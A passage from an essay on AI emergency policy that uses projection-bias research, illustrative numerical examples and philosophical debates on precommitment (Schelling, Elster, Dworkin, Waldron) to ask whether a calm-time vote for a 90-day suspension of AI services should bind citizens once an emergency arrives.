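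DW reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirms that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Users suddenly lost these models for nearly three weeks, for reasons of national security. But they could still use other AI systems, and they had never voted on whether the government should be able to impose such controls.

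The episode does illustrate how a government may act when there is no advance commitment. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other government agencies reviewed the order, and that a senior Commerce official said no such review was needed. The government did not publish the order. So if a country rejects the suspension clause, a few officials may decide for its citizens, with little time and in an emotional state of their own, and their decision may not be what citizens want on the day. A calm commitment that matches the citizens' later preference only moderately well could still match it better than the officials' decision would.

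### The suspension clause with numbers

The projection bias model can show when a mistaken forecast would matter. Suppose a citizen's support for the clause is a score, positive if she wants the suspension and negative if she wants it lifted. Her score, invented for this example, is +4 in the calm year, but it would be +9 if the event frightened her and −1 once she had lost the services she relies on. Her α, the share of a coming change that she fails to foresee, is 0.4, close to one of the estimates from the snack experiment.

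Her forecast is 60% of the true later score plus 40% of her calm score. This gives 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7 for fear and 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = 1 for loss.

| State when the clause takes effect | True support | Support she predicts while calm | Does she foresee which side she will be on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | +9 | +7 | Yes |
| Without the services | −1 | +1 | No |

Both forecasts are wrong by two points. If she is frightened, the mistake is harmless, because she supports the suspension even more strongly than she expected to. If she has lost the services, she wants the suspension lifted, although she expected to support it.

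Even a small bias can produce this second mistake. With these scores, she would wrongly expect to approve at any α above 0.2. Students who named a price for a mug they might win had an α of about 0.94. If she were as poor at imagining loss as they were, she would predict a score of +3.7 and expect hardly any change.

The people with the most to lose may correctly predict which side they would take. Suppose a man is also at +4 while calm but would be at −6 during the suspension, because his mother's treatment depends on the systems. He predicts 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 4 = −2, so he expects to object but underestimates how strongly. With a calm score of +4 and an α of 0.4, only people whose true score would fall between zero and about −2.7 wrongly expect to keep approving. The suspension would moderately inconvenience these people, and there may be a lot of them.

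Opponents can make the opposite mistake. A woman whose support for a law is −2 in the calm year and would be +1 when frightened predicts that it will be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so she votes against a law she would narrowly want in the emergency.

Even a perfect forecast might not have changed the first citizen's vote. Suppose she thinks fear will dominate with probability *q* and weights her two possible later scores accordingly. Her expected support is then 9*q* − (1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 1, which is positive whenever *q* is above 0.1. She should still vote for the clause unless she is at least 90% sure that the loss will matter more to her than the fear. A mismatch in one likely state therefore doesn't prove that the vote was a mistake. This calculation assumes that support felt in one state can be weighed against support felt in another, and which preference to count is partly a moral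 question.

In a real suspension she might pass through both states. On the first evening she would be frightened and think she had voted for exactly the right law. By the third week her fear might have faded while the clinic was still closed, and she would want the suspension lifted. She could give opposite answers to polls on the second and twentieth days, and both would accurately reflect how she felt at the time.

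The formula also can't represent a voter who is wrong about which way their view will change, such as someone who expects fear to make them support the suspension but finds that anger makes them oppose it.

### Did the alarm of 2026 change opinions?

Invented scores can only show what might happen. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same people about AI policy before and after a frightening event, or make some people afraid or angry in an experiment and then ask them. A search of news reports and pollsters' websites from 2025 and 2026 found neither kind of study, although academic researchers may have run one. The search also found no survey of how users or other citizens felt about the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

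Ordinary polls are poor evidence on this question. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, 33% at the right pace and 6% too slowly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov it was moving too fast (Çelebi, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that after the September alarm, 64% thought the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

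Opinion was 5 points more cautious than in January but 7 points less cautious than in May. The January and May polls differ by 12 points, more than either shift, although both were taken before the alarm. Different pollsters asked different samples in different words, which could easily account for all of these changes. We therefore can't conclude either that the alarm changed nothing or that it changed a lot.

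YouGov has asked the same question repeatedly, which allows a better comparison. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. In September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The surveys are three years apart, so most of the increase among liberals may have come well before the alarm. But if the warnings had frightened everyone, conservatives should have become more worried too.

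The parties differ in a similar way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. President Trump had publicly opposed slowing down, and some Republicans may have taken their view from him. A voter trying to predict her reaction to a dangerous event might therefore need to predict both how frightened she will be and what her party's leaders will say. Participants in the experiments on thirst, mugs and dancing did not have to predict any comparable influence on their reactions.

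British opinion may also have responded to the same series of warnings, which preceded YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. But people can become more worried about AI and still oppose a suspension, just as anxious Americans in 2001 were more likely to oppose military action.

Researchers could get better evidence without a disaster. If a pollster asks people about AI every day, researchers could compare those who happened to answer just before a major warning with those who answered just after, as Germann and colleagues did with the London Bridge attacks. That would measure the change in opinion. To measure the forecasting error as well, they would have to ask people in a quiet month how they expected to feel about a suspension after such a warning, then ask the same people how they felt about it after a warning came.

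### How far the comparison with hunger, stage fright and illness goes

Until someone does this research, the case for expecting a mismatch depends on how closely an AI emergency resembles the situations psychologists have studied. Some features are very similar. Users of AI systems would be giving up something they already have, as the mug owners were. The emergency would also change people's emotional state just as their choice took effect, as the approaching performance did for the nervous students.

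The studies cover familiar states such as hunger and embarrassment, but no electorate has lived through 90 days without AI systems it depends on. This difference may matter less than one would expect, because experience did not help people much in the studies. Smokers underestimated their own cravings, and women who had given birth before still changed their minds about pain relief during labour.

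Experience does usually teach people which way their wants will change, however. Someone who is full knows that hunger will make crisps more attractive and misjudges only how much. But a citizen may not know whether a dangerous event would make her want AI systems off, because she fears them, or on, because she needs them to cope. People with bipolar disorder can plan for mania because they remember earlier episodes. The alarm and the withdrawal of 2026 gave some people a little experience of fearing AI and of losing access to it. If people learn as narrowly as the buyers' agents did in the mug market, these experiences will not prepare them for a confirmed disaster.

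A dangerous AI event may also be harder to recognize than hunger, because experts could disagree for months about whether one has occurred. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that it is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

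Doubt of this kind can change a citizen's mind without any emotion. In the first numerical example, she preferred the suspension if the probability of disaster was above 0.2, and she supposed that a confirmed event would put it at 0.3. This assumes that the official body is right. If the probability is 0.3 when the event is real and close to zero when it is a false alarm, she wants the suspension only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the event is real, since 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. She may have pictured an unmistakable disaster when she voted. If she faces a disputed report instead, she can consistently oppose the suspension, having mispredicted the event rather than her own preferences.

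The body that confirms the event may have reasons not to. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because a costly safeguard or even a pause would follow. An official body would have no products to sell, but it would know that its announcement would shut down services across the country. It might wait for more certainty than voters intended when they approved the clause.

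The main weakness of the comparison is that an AI emergency brings new facts along with the fear. Hunger doesn't teach people anything about crisps, but an AI incident can teach them a lot about how capable the systems are and how carefully companies supervise them. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi writes that many people became far more alarmed in 2026 as details of a security incident at OpenAI came out, and argues that they were right to, given what they had believed before. If he is right, these people were less informed when they were calmer.

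Whom people trust affects how they respond to such facts. In June the government withheld its order, so anyone judging the withdrawal had to rely partly on trust. In September Sacks said that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, their warnings would prove to have been an attempt to shape regulation or influence the election. A citizen who becomes more afraid after hearing from Amodei, or less afraid after hearing from Sacks, may be learning something or may only be following a side, and she will find it hard to tell which.

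Illness is probably the closest comparison, because it also gives people new information while putting them in a hot state. A patient who wants less treatment after a hospital stay may be exhausted, but she has also learned what treatment is like. The ADVANCE participants still had that knowledge when researchers asked them again months later, yet their preferences had almost returned to where they began, which suggests that exhaustion explained most of the change. The equivalent for the suspension clause would be to ask citizens again once they were calm and the investigators had published their findings, but the 90 days might well be over by then.

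## Whether the calm preference or the later one should count

A country that adopts the suspension clause has to decide beforehand whether to follow the preference its citizens had when they voted or the one they have on the day, because a suspension may end before they are calm again. Research on forecasting errors seems to support following the later preference, since the calm one may rest on a bad forecast of how they would feel.

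### An argument against calm commitments

The case for the later preference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Calm citizens mispredict what they will want when a commitment takes effect.
2. A commitment has authority only if it matches what the people it binds want when it applies.
3. Calm commitments therefore lack authority.

Psychologists have good evidence that people mispredict their preferences about snacks, mugs and dancing in public, but the standard experiments do not cover emergency laws. Even if calm citizens do mispredict, the law may still match their later wishes. A citizen who predicts while calm that her support score will be 7, then feels 9 when frightened, has mispredicted, but the law still gives her what she wants. Odysseus knew exactly what he would want, and the ropes still frustrated him. The argument needs evidence that calm commitments often leave people wanting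 the opposite, and the experiments do not show this.

The claim about authority has a deeper problem, because authority matters mostly when people would rather not comply. If a loan bound a borrower only while she felt like repaying it, nobody would lend to her. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, points out that a promise is powerful only if others believe the person who made it has to keep it. Similarly, most people would say that a citizen who voted against the clause should obey it. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that majority decision respects people by giving each person's view equal weight. If he is right, the clause gets its authority from the way the country adopted it, and a mistaken forecast doesn't remove that authority.

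A weaker claim still holds, because some choices are made only to give people what they will want later. Schelling's example is someone who decides in summer whether to book a skiing holiday and wants her winter preferences to prevail. If a citizen approved the clause for that purpose and finds on the day that she doesn't want the suspension, she has lost her reason for approving it. A neighbour who voted for it to protect other people may still have his reason.

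The argument also assumes that the voter has a settled later preference for the commitment to match. In an earlier example, a voter felt the suspension as a loss of 20 on the day of the announcement and 8 by the fourth week, while carrying on without it had an expected loss of 15. If the suspension feels like 20 for the first 21 days and 8 for the other 69, the average is (21 × 20 + 69 × 8)/90, or 10.8. She would vote to lift the suspension if asked on any of the first 21 days, to keep it if asked on any later day, and to keep it if she judged the 90 days as a whole. All three are later preferences, and the premise about authority doesn't determine which one the clause has to match.

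### The Ulysses argument

Odysseus is the model for the opposing argument. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim behind it, that people make cold decisions to forestall later hot ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Fear, craving and other hot states can distort people's judgement.
2. Calm people know that this will happen to them.
3. People may stop themselves from acting on judgement that they know will be distorted.
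4. Calm people may therefore bind their later selves, and others should hold them to it.

Schelling illustrates the idea with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith has to seal the stump with a red-hot iron. Ahab begs him not to, and three sailors hold him down. Schelling says nobody doubts that the sailors did what they had to, although Ahab fully understood what was about to happen and what an untreated wound would do to him. When the story resumes, he bears them no grudge.

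Schelling then questions his own verdict. He thinks that in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards, but he admits to saying this "with a fearlessness that makes my decision suspect", because nobody is about to burn him. Gratitude doesn't settle the matter either, since a patient who recovers and thanks everyone might want to take back his thanks if he hears that his other leg needs the same treatment. Schelling concludes that he cannot tell whether an hour of extreme pain is more than life is worth, just as he could not weigh one person's pain against another person's life, and that he is taking sides when he favors the Ahab who wants to live.

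Schelling remarks that he writes about getting up in the morning only when he is awake, so the self that might prefer to stay in bed has no say. Legislators may be biased in the same way when they write emergency laws, because they draft most contingency plans in calm years, when they are not afraid.

According to Schelling, Elster suggested treating the self that plans ahead as the authentic one, because usually only one self plans and tries to restrain the other, while the other thinks only about the present episode. This test gives the expected answer for Odysseus, but it is less convincing for someone with anorexia, who may plan carefully to stop herself from eating. It could also fail in politics, because a frightened legislature can pass laws to bind its calmer successors.

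Schelling suspects that the search for an authentic self may be a mistake. He imagines a patient who begs every night to die and is relieved every midday that nobody listened. Both wishes may be authentic, in which case the patient's carers have to be fair to two selves with opposite needs. Unlike this patient, or people who write psychiatric self-binding directives, most citizens who vote on the suspension clause will have been in only one of the two states.

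### A gap that cuts both ways

The empathy gap weakens the claim that calm people know what will happen to them. They know that fear will affect them but underestimate how much, and this can lead to opposite mistakes. A citizen who underestimates how strongly she will want to lift the suspension may see no need for a strict rule on repeal, and so leave the suspension too easy to lift. Another who underestimates how hard the suspension will be to bear may accept 90 days when he would otherwise have chosen 30. The gap therefore doesn't show whether the laws a country passes in calm times are too weak or too strict.

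Frightened people also make forecasting errors, because they expect their present wishes to last. On the second day of a suspension, a majority might vote to permanently abolish the clause because they can't bear to lose the services, or to permanently ban the systems because the danger terrifies them. A month later, many of them may want neither. This is a good reason not to make permanent decisions in a hot state, but a weaker reason to ignore what people want that day, because they may be right about today even if they are wrong about next month.

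Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote on end-of-life decisions that empathy gaps "do not imply which preference is correct". They describe a study that illustrates how hard this is to judge. Researchers asked people how much of their life they would give up for a better death, for example one with less pain and more family support. The median answer was 21.6 months among people under 40 and zero among people over 40. Older people may understand the value of those months better because they have fewer left, or they may be more afraid of dying. The two groups also belong to different generations, so the difference may have nothing to do with being close to death.

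According to the footnote, one of the two possible mistakes can also do more harm than the other. Unwanted treatment may prolong suffering, which doctors can relieve, but a patient who dies for lack of treatment she wanted cannot be brought back. This is a reason to favour whichever preference, calm or hot, risks less permanent harm. For the suspension clause, that will often mean leaving the systems off, since services can resume after 90 days and a disaster may be irreversible. But some people might die because a clinic could not treat them, so the answer depends on how many people the suspension would harm permanently.

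### Earlier wishes and changed people

Philosophers have debated earlier and later wishes most closely in cases of dementia. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) defends precedent autonomy, the right of a competent person to decide how others will treat her once she can no longer run her own life. One reason to respect people's choices is that they usually know their own interests best. Dworkin concedes that this gives little support to advance directives, because people are not the best judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered. He prefers a second reason, that people are entitled to shape their lives by their own values, even when they choose badly. A woman who refuses life-prolonging treatment in case of dementia is deciding what kind of life she wants to have led, which she can do without predicting how dementia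 will feel.

Dworkin tests his view on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document saying that he must not be given blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. In one version, the man needs blood, finds that he wants to live and pleads for a transfusion. Dworkin would give him one, even if everyone were sure that he would be appalled the next day. In another, the man demands blood after an accident has deranged him. Dworkin would then follow the document, because the man never changed his mind while he was competent.

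Dworkin's argument therefore gives little support to holding frightened citizens to a vote they cast when calm. A frightened citizen is usually still competent, so her present decision replaces her earlier one, as the first Witness's did. By the same reasoning, the sailors should perhaps have listened to Ahab, at least until the iron touched him.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejects precedent autonomy even for some patients with dementia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections she made in 1986. One is that a decision about treatment can affect only the present and the future, so there is no use in serving interests the patient no longer has. The other is that someone whose psychology has changed drastically may no longer be the same person, and one person should not control another's life.

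Dworkin answers the first objection by distinguishing experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests in having what one cares about become a reality. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and others can look after the boat for his sake even after his death. In the same way, carers can spare a woman a life she thought undignified, even if she no longer remembers thinking so. Dworkin answers the second objection by saying that the patient is still the same person, and he admits that many of his conclusions would fail if she were not.

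Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and participate in her life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018), she supports this with research on how well patients adapt to a life they once dreaded. That research is a strong argument against directives that people sign because they expect to be miserable. It is a weaker argument against the directive of someone who thinks dementia would be degrading however pleasant it felt, because she has made no prediction about her happiness.

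The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska objects to where Dworkin draws the line. According to the encyclopedia, she argues that patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things such as their family, even if they are too confused to act on those values. A woman who once prized independence above everything may now care mainly about her children. Jaworska thinks the woman's present values should guide her treatment, and that carers should help her act on them. If a patient's values still count when she is confused, it is hard to see why a citizen's values would stop counting because of a week of fear.

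Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman whose ideals change without illness or fright. He is a socialist who will inherit a large estate, and he plans to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. Years later, he asks her to consent. Parfit suggests that she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older man cannot release her from it.

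The nobleman is a better model for lasting changes in values than for fear, because the older man's judgement may be perfectly clear. Part of the example's appeal is that the peasants would gain the land. If the young man had been a snob who made his wife promise never to let him befriend a peasant, few people would want her to keep the promise, so the merit of the cause seems to matter at least as much as which self came first.

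In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are impossible to imagine properly beforehand and also change what people value. A person can't work out in advance how good such an experience will be for her, and afterwards she judges it by values that the experience helped to create. In the projection bias model, people fall short of a correct prediction by some fraction, but Paul doubts that a correct prediction is available at all. Ninety days without AI systems that people depend on might be such an experience for some of them. They could end up caring less about convenience, or more, and neither their old values nor their new ones would be a neutral basis for deciding whether the suspension was worthwhile.

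### When a majority binds everyone

Odysseus bound only himself, whereas voters in a referendum bind everybody. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how the consent of the governed can be compatible with a constitution that pre-empts the consent of later generations. János Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains Holmes's answer. Individuals can't act together until they have agreed on a way of making decisions, and they can't decide anything else if that procedure is always open to dispute. Rules that are hard to change therefore enable later generations to govern themselves. Many political theorists add that communities can suffer from mass hysteria or temptation, and that a constitution can protect their basic principles until it passes.

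Waldron disagrees, most directly in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (Waldron, 1998). Kis sets out several of his objections:

- Choosing a procedure is not like being tied to a mast, because it does not rule out particular decisions.
- Outbreaks of hysteria are short, so a compulsory delay would deal with them without taking power away from the majority.
- Odysseus was lucid when he gave his orders and bewitched when he tried to cancel them, but a later majority that rejects an earlier one's law may simply disagree with it in good faith.
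- The crew followed precise instructions, whereas judges who apply abstract principles have to use their own judgement.

Good-faith disagreement seems the most damaging objection to the Ulysses argument in politics, because it removes the reason for trusting the earlier decision more than the later one. Waldron's point about judgement also applies to the suspension clause, because the official body has to decide whether a real event fits the definition voters approved. That is harder than keeping Ulysses tied to the mast.

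Kis replies that people can have good reason to bind themselves even if nobody ever becomes irrational. One procedure may be more likely than another to produce correct decisions, and a community can commit itself to the better one. He also points out that Waldron's objections would count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports, since representatives are a small minority who use their own judgement and often disagree with the public. This is a fair reply, but it requires supporters of the suspension clause to show that a vote in a calm year is more likely to be right than a vote on the day, and the empathy gap is not evidence of that.

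Elster came to doubt the comparison he had helped make famous. In *Ulises revisitado*, the Spanish version of a later essay, he says he had taken the idea of a society binding itself more seriously than it deserved. He quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this extreme but closer to the truth than the opposite view. One of his examples is the French constitution of 1791, which barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The king had threatened the assembly with troops two years earlier and had no part in writing the rule.

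A bare majority can use a constitution to protect a law it favours after it loses its majority. In Elster's example, 51% of a constitutional assembly favour a law but expect public opinion to turn against them, so they make repeal require 67%. If the suspension clause had the same rule, the suspension would stay in force even if 60% of citizens wanted to lift it on the day. Those 60% might include people who voted against the clause and others who were children when it passed.

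Elster also observes that a society usually has no outsider to enforce its commitments, although international bodies such as the IMF can sometimes do so. Without such an enforcer, determined citizens can always act outside the constitution, and binding them too tightly may make them more likely to do so. He still accepts that some societies bind themselves, as when the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90 created a court with the power to strike down parliament's own laws. The suspension clause would be a mixed case, because the people who vote for it bind themselves along with everyone else. The dissertation *Ulysses Rebound* argues that people can have commitments they didn't choose, and that whether someone is committed is often outside that person's control. Even if that is true of citizens and constitutions, it doesn't show that citizens should obey this particular law.

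### Does panic make emergency decisions worse?

Waldron and his opponents both treat hysteria as something a country should guard against. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule question this in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which argues that courts should defer to the government in emergencies. They point out that fear can improve decisions by making governments act on dangers they had neglected, and they see little evidence that frightened officials systematically choose worse policies. Even if officials panic, judges may too, and judges know less about the threat.

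Critics such as the law professor David Cole reply that governments have repeatedly overreacted in emergencies, usually at the expense of minorities and foreigners. Cole also thinks courts help more than Posner and Vermeule think, because even a ruling that comes after an emergency can restrain the government in the next one.

Both sides can find support in the American internment of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War. When Congress apologised in 1988, it blamed racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and a failure of political leadership, as Cole's side would expect. But President Roosevelt signed the order more than ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, so delay did not prevent the mistake, which is awkward for Waldron. The courts did not correct it either, which supports Posner and Vermeule. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans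 from the West Coast.

The psychological evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Anxious Americans were less well informed in 2001, and fear and anger change which policies people support, but neither finding shows that the new choices are worse. Critics can't show this by using calm people's preferences as the standard for good decisions, because that assumes the calm preference is better.

### Three versions of the suspension clause

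Suppose a woman voted for the clause because she expected a suspension to cost her less than carrying on. On the day, she wants the suspension lifted. Her reason differs in three versions of the story:

- **New facts:** Investigators find that engineers have already repaired the fault, so carrying on is less dangerous than she supposed.
- **Only fear:** She has learned nothing new, but she is terrified that a foreign rival will use the 90 days to get ahead. In a month the fear will have passed.
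- **Dependence:** She is calm, but she has built a business around the systems since the vote. A suspension would now cost her more than carrying on, and it still would next year.

| Position | New facts | Only fear | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument against calm commitments | Lift | Lift | Lift |
| Ulysses argument | Lift | Keep | Unclear |
| Dworkin's view of a competent person | Lift | Lift | Lift |
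| Waldron, if most citizens agree with her | Lift | Lift, perhaps after a delay | Lift |

Nearly everyone can agree that a later preference should count when new facts justify it. Schelling imagines a man who has bound himself never to smoke and then learns that he is terminally ill, or that someone has invented harmless tobacco. Holding him to his vow would no longer protect his health. But it is hard to design a way out that he could not also use when he merely craved a cigarette. The woman has the same problem, because she may mistake her fear for a response to evidence. Her later preference should prevail if the investigators' findings would also have changed her mind in the calm year.

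The case for the calm preference is strongest when fear alone has changed her mind. The danger is the same as she supposed when she voted, and she will probably return to her earlier view within weeks. If the law had to match her wishes at every moment, the country would lift the suspension now and reimpose it a month later, which would protect nobody. Her distress still matters, as Ahab's pain did, and if the suspension were causing serious harm, the fact that her fear would pass would not be enough to justify keeping it. The Ulysses argument would also hold her to 90 days if fear of AI made her want to extend the suspension to three years.

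Dependence is the hardest version because her judgement is sound and her loss is real, which removes the usual reason for overriding a later preference. If she approved the clause only because she expected to want it, she has a good case for lifting the suspension. But other supporters may have voted yes because they expected people to become too dependent to switch the systems off. *Ulysses Revisited* (2009) lists changes of preference, along with passion, among the things people may want to protect themselves against. Like Parfit's nobleman, these supporters were guarding against such a change to protect other people as well as their own ideals.

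It then matters how many citizens have become dependent. Suppose a disaster would harm every citizen equally, so that carrying on has an expected loss of 15 for each. If a quarter are dependent and would lose 20 from a suspension, while the rest would lose 10, the average loss is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5, and the suspension is still better for the country as a whole. If three quarters are dependent, the average is 17.5, and the suspension is worse. In the first case, a majority would vote to keep the suspension even on the day, but each dependent citizen would lose 5 more than they gained. They could reasonably ask the others for compensation, whichever vote the country followed.

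## Ways to make advance choices less dependent on the calm state

Whether a country follows the calm preference or the later one, it would do better if the two conflicted less often. It can reduce these conflicts by helping calm people predict more accurately or by leaving them less to decide. Psychologists have tested several ways to improve predictions, mostly on students and on people imagining an illness. The rules that rely less on prediction come mainly from medicine and constitutional law, and are supported more by argument than by experiments.

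### A small dose of the later state

In one of the mug experiments, students acting as buyers' agents received $10, made a single offer to a randomly chosen owner, and kept whatever was left if the owner accepted. According to Van Boven and colleagues, the agents offered $6.19 on average, but the owners wanted $7.38. Only a quarter of the offers succeeded, and the agents earned an average of 93 cents. An offer of $8 would have succeeded three times in four and earned them $1.50 on average.

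The researchers then repeated the task with new agents and gave some of them a mug to keep. These agents offered $6.24 on average, compared with $5.36 for agents without a mug, and made higher profits. They also thought they would want more for a mug of their own ($5.91 compared with $5.06), and this difference statistically accounted for their higher offers. Owning a mug seems to have helped them imagine how other owners felt, but their average offer was still too low, well below $8. It was also barely higher than the average offer from agents without mugs in the earlier experiment, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

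In the experiment by Van Boven and colleagues, frightening and infuriating films had a similar effect on students who predicted whether they would dance for money. The films closed most of the gap between predictions and real choices in the share who said yes, but only about a third of the gap in the payment students wanted. Calm students thought they would dance for $8.68, those who had watched a film for $17.01, and those who really faced the performance for $33.34. The researchers suspect that a film arouses weaker emotions than a real performance.

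Fear and anger were about equally effective at correcting predictions about dancing, but they can push people towards different policies. Showing voters a frightening film before a referendum on the suspension clause might produce a different result from showing them an infuriating one, and the organiser could claim to be correcting the same error in either case. Until someone knows which emotion the event will produce, choosing a film means favouring one side of the referendum.

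### Reminding people that they adapt

Other exercises address people's tendency to overlook how well they will cope. In a 2005 study by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, people rated the quality of life with paraplegia higher after recalling an upsetting event in their own lives and considering how their feelings about it had changed. Exercises that drew attention to the rest of life had little effect on such ratings, although Wilson and Gilbert (2005) credit them with moderating football fans' forecasts. The difference may arise because a match is easier to put out of one's mind than a disability.

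The evidence that these exercises change what people would choose is less clear. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, asked 359 people to weigh programmes that saved people with paraplegia against programmes that saved healthy people. Those who had first thought about adaptation placed more value on the lives of people with paraplegia. But Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008), in *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, found no effect when 1,117 people valued four chronic conditions. They suggest that the exercise changes how people think an illness would feel, but not how much they would give up to avoid it.

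If so, the exercise corrects the forecast that matters less for a vote. The suggestion doesn't fit easily with the 2005 study, which also measured trade-offs. One possible explanation is that people reconsider more readily when the trade-off concerns other people's lives.

Reminders about adaptation can also make people too optimistic. Peeters, Smith and colleagues found that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve more than it did. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients adapted if the colostomy was permanent but not if surgeons might be able to reverse it. A 90-day suspension is temporary, so people may wait for it to end instead of getting used to it.

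### Learning from people who have been through it

Another remedy is to ask someone who has experienced the event instead of imagining it. Gilbert (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with five-minute speed dates. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a date more accurately when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with the same man than when they had seen his profile. Three quarters of them thought the profile would be more useful. A report to the National Science Foundation on this research adds that people expect friends' experiences to be a better guide than strangers', although the two were equally useful.

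In real life, people usually know something about the event as well. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, asked 591 people, nearly all students, how happy they would be after a year with a medical condition. One group read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Another learned only that ten people with the condition rated their happiness at 6.5 on a nine-point scale, and a third received both the description and the rating. Predicted happiness was highest among those who knew only the patients' rating and lowest among those who had only the description.

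Even people who knew only the rating expected to be less happy than the patients were. They seem to have believed that they would react differently from others, and basing the rating on more patients did not change this. The respondents never developed kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to assume that the patients' happiness was a fair guide to how happy the respondents would have been.

Personal accounts may be more persuasive than ratings. In *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain (2010) interviewed 200 people in two South Yorkshire towns. Half valued life with mild, moderate and severe rheumatoid arthritis, listened to three recordings of patients, and then valued the same conditions again. Most of their valuations rose. The measures included how many years of life they would give up for full health, so the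 recordings changed trade-offs as well as expected feelings. The researchers think the recordings worked better than Damschroder's exercise because the recordings dealt with the illness being valued.

The respondents may also have changed their answers to please the interviewer. The study's tests do not include the cleanest check, a comparison of first answers between people who had heard the recordings and people who had not. The recordings may have been too cheerful, because they came from a website that aims to support patients. One speaker, for example, had taken up swimming five mornings a week.

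### Does deliberation change the answer?

More thought should help if calm people choose badly out of carelessness. *Intuitive vs deliberative approaches to making decisions about life support* (2019) reports a randomised trial with 199 hospital patients aged 60 or over who had serious cancer, heart disease or lung disease. The researchers gave 97 patients a distracting mental task and told them to answer at once from instinct. The other 102 were told to think carefully and explain their answers.

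| Choice in an imagined scenario | Instinct | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a feeding tube | 42% | 44% |
| Accept antibiotics for a life-threatening infection when terminally ill | 39% | 43% |
| Try a ventilator | 59% | 60% |
| Accept a tracheostomy tube | 37% | 41% |
| Choose a palliative approach, focused on comfort | 30% | 45% |

Deliberation made no reliable difference to the four choices about life support, although the trial was too small to rule out differences of about 10 points. Patients who deliberated were more likely to choose palliative care, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.04). With five independent questions, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 by luck alone is about 23%. Instinctive answers matched how patients valued the resulting states of health at least as well as considered answers did.

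Both groups were ill and in hospital, so the trial shows little about whether deliberation helps healthy people foresee illness. It provides some evidence about hurry, which researchers studying empathy gaps have neglected. Patients who had to answer immediately, while partly distracted, mostly chose what they would have chosen with time to think. But the decisions were imagined, and legislators in a real emergency would also be short of facts.

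### Crisis exercises and citizens' assemblies

A government could apply the mug findings by switching off a ministry's AI systems for a day before drafting the suspension clause. Officials would find out which services fail and might notice how attached they are to the systems.

Research on disability simulations suggests that officials might also learn something false from a one-day exercise. Van Boven and colleagues report that people who simulate blindness feel more sympathy for blind people but think them less competent. The simulation shows what it is like to become blind, but not to live with blindness after years of practice. The exercise would likewise show officials only the first day of a suspension.

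This could reverse a decision. In an earlier example, a voter felt the suspension as a loss of 20 at first but only 10.8 on average, while carrying on had an expected loss of 15. She would reject the clause if she judged by the first day alone, although the average suggests she should approve it. An exercise could also lead officials to underestimate fear, since everyone taking part knows there is no danger. Longer exercises, or visits from people who have managed without the systems for months, would reduce the first problem but not the second.

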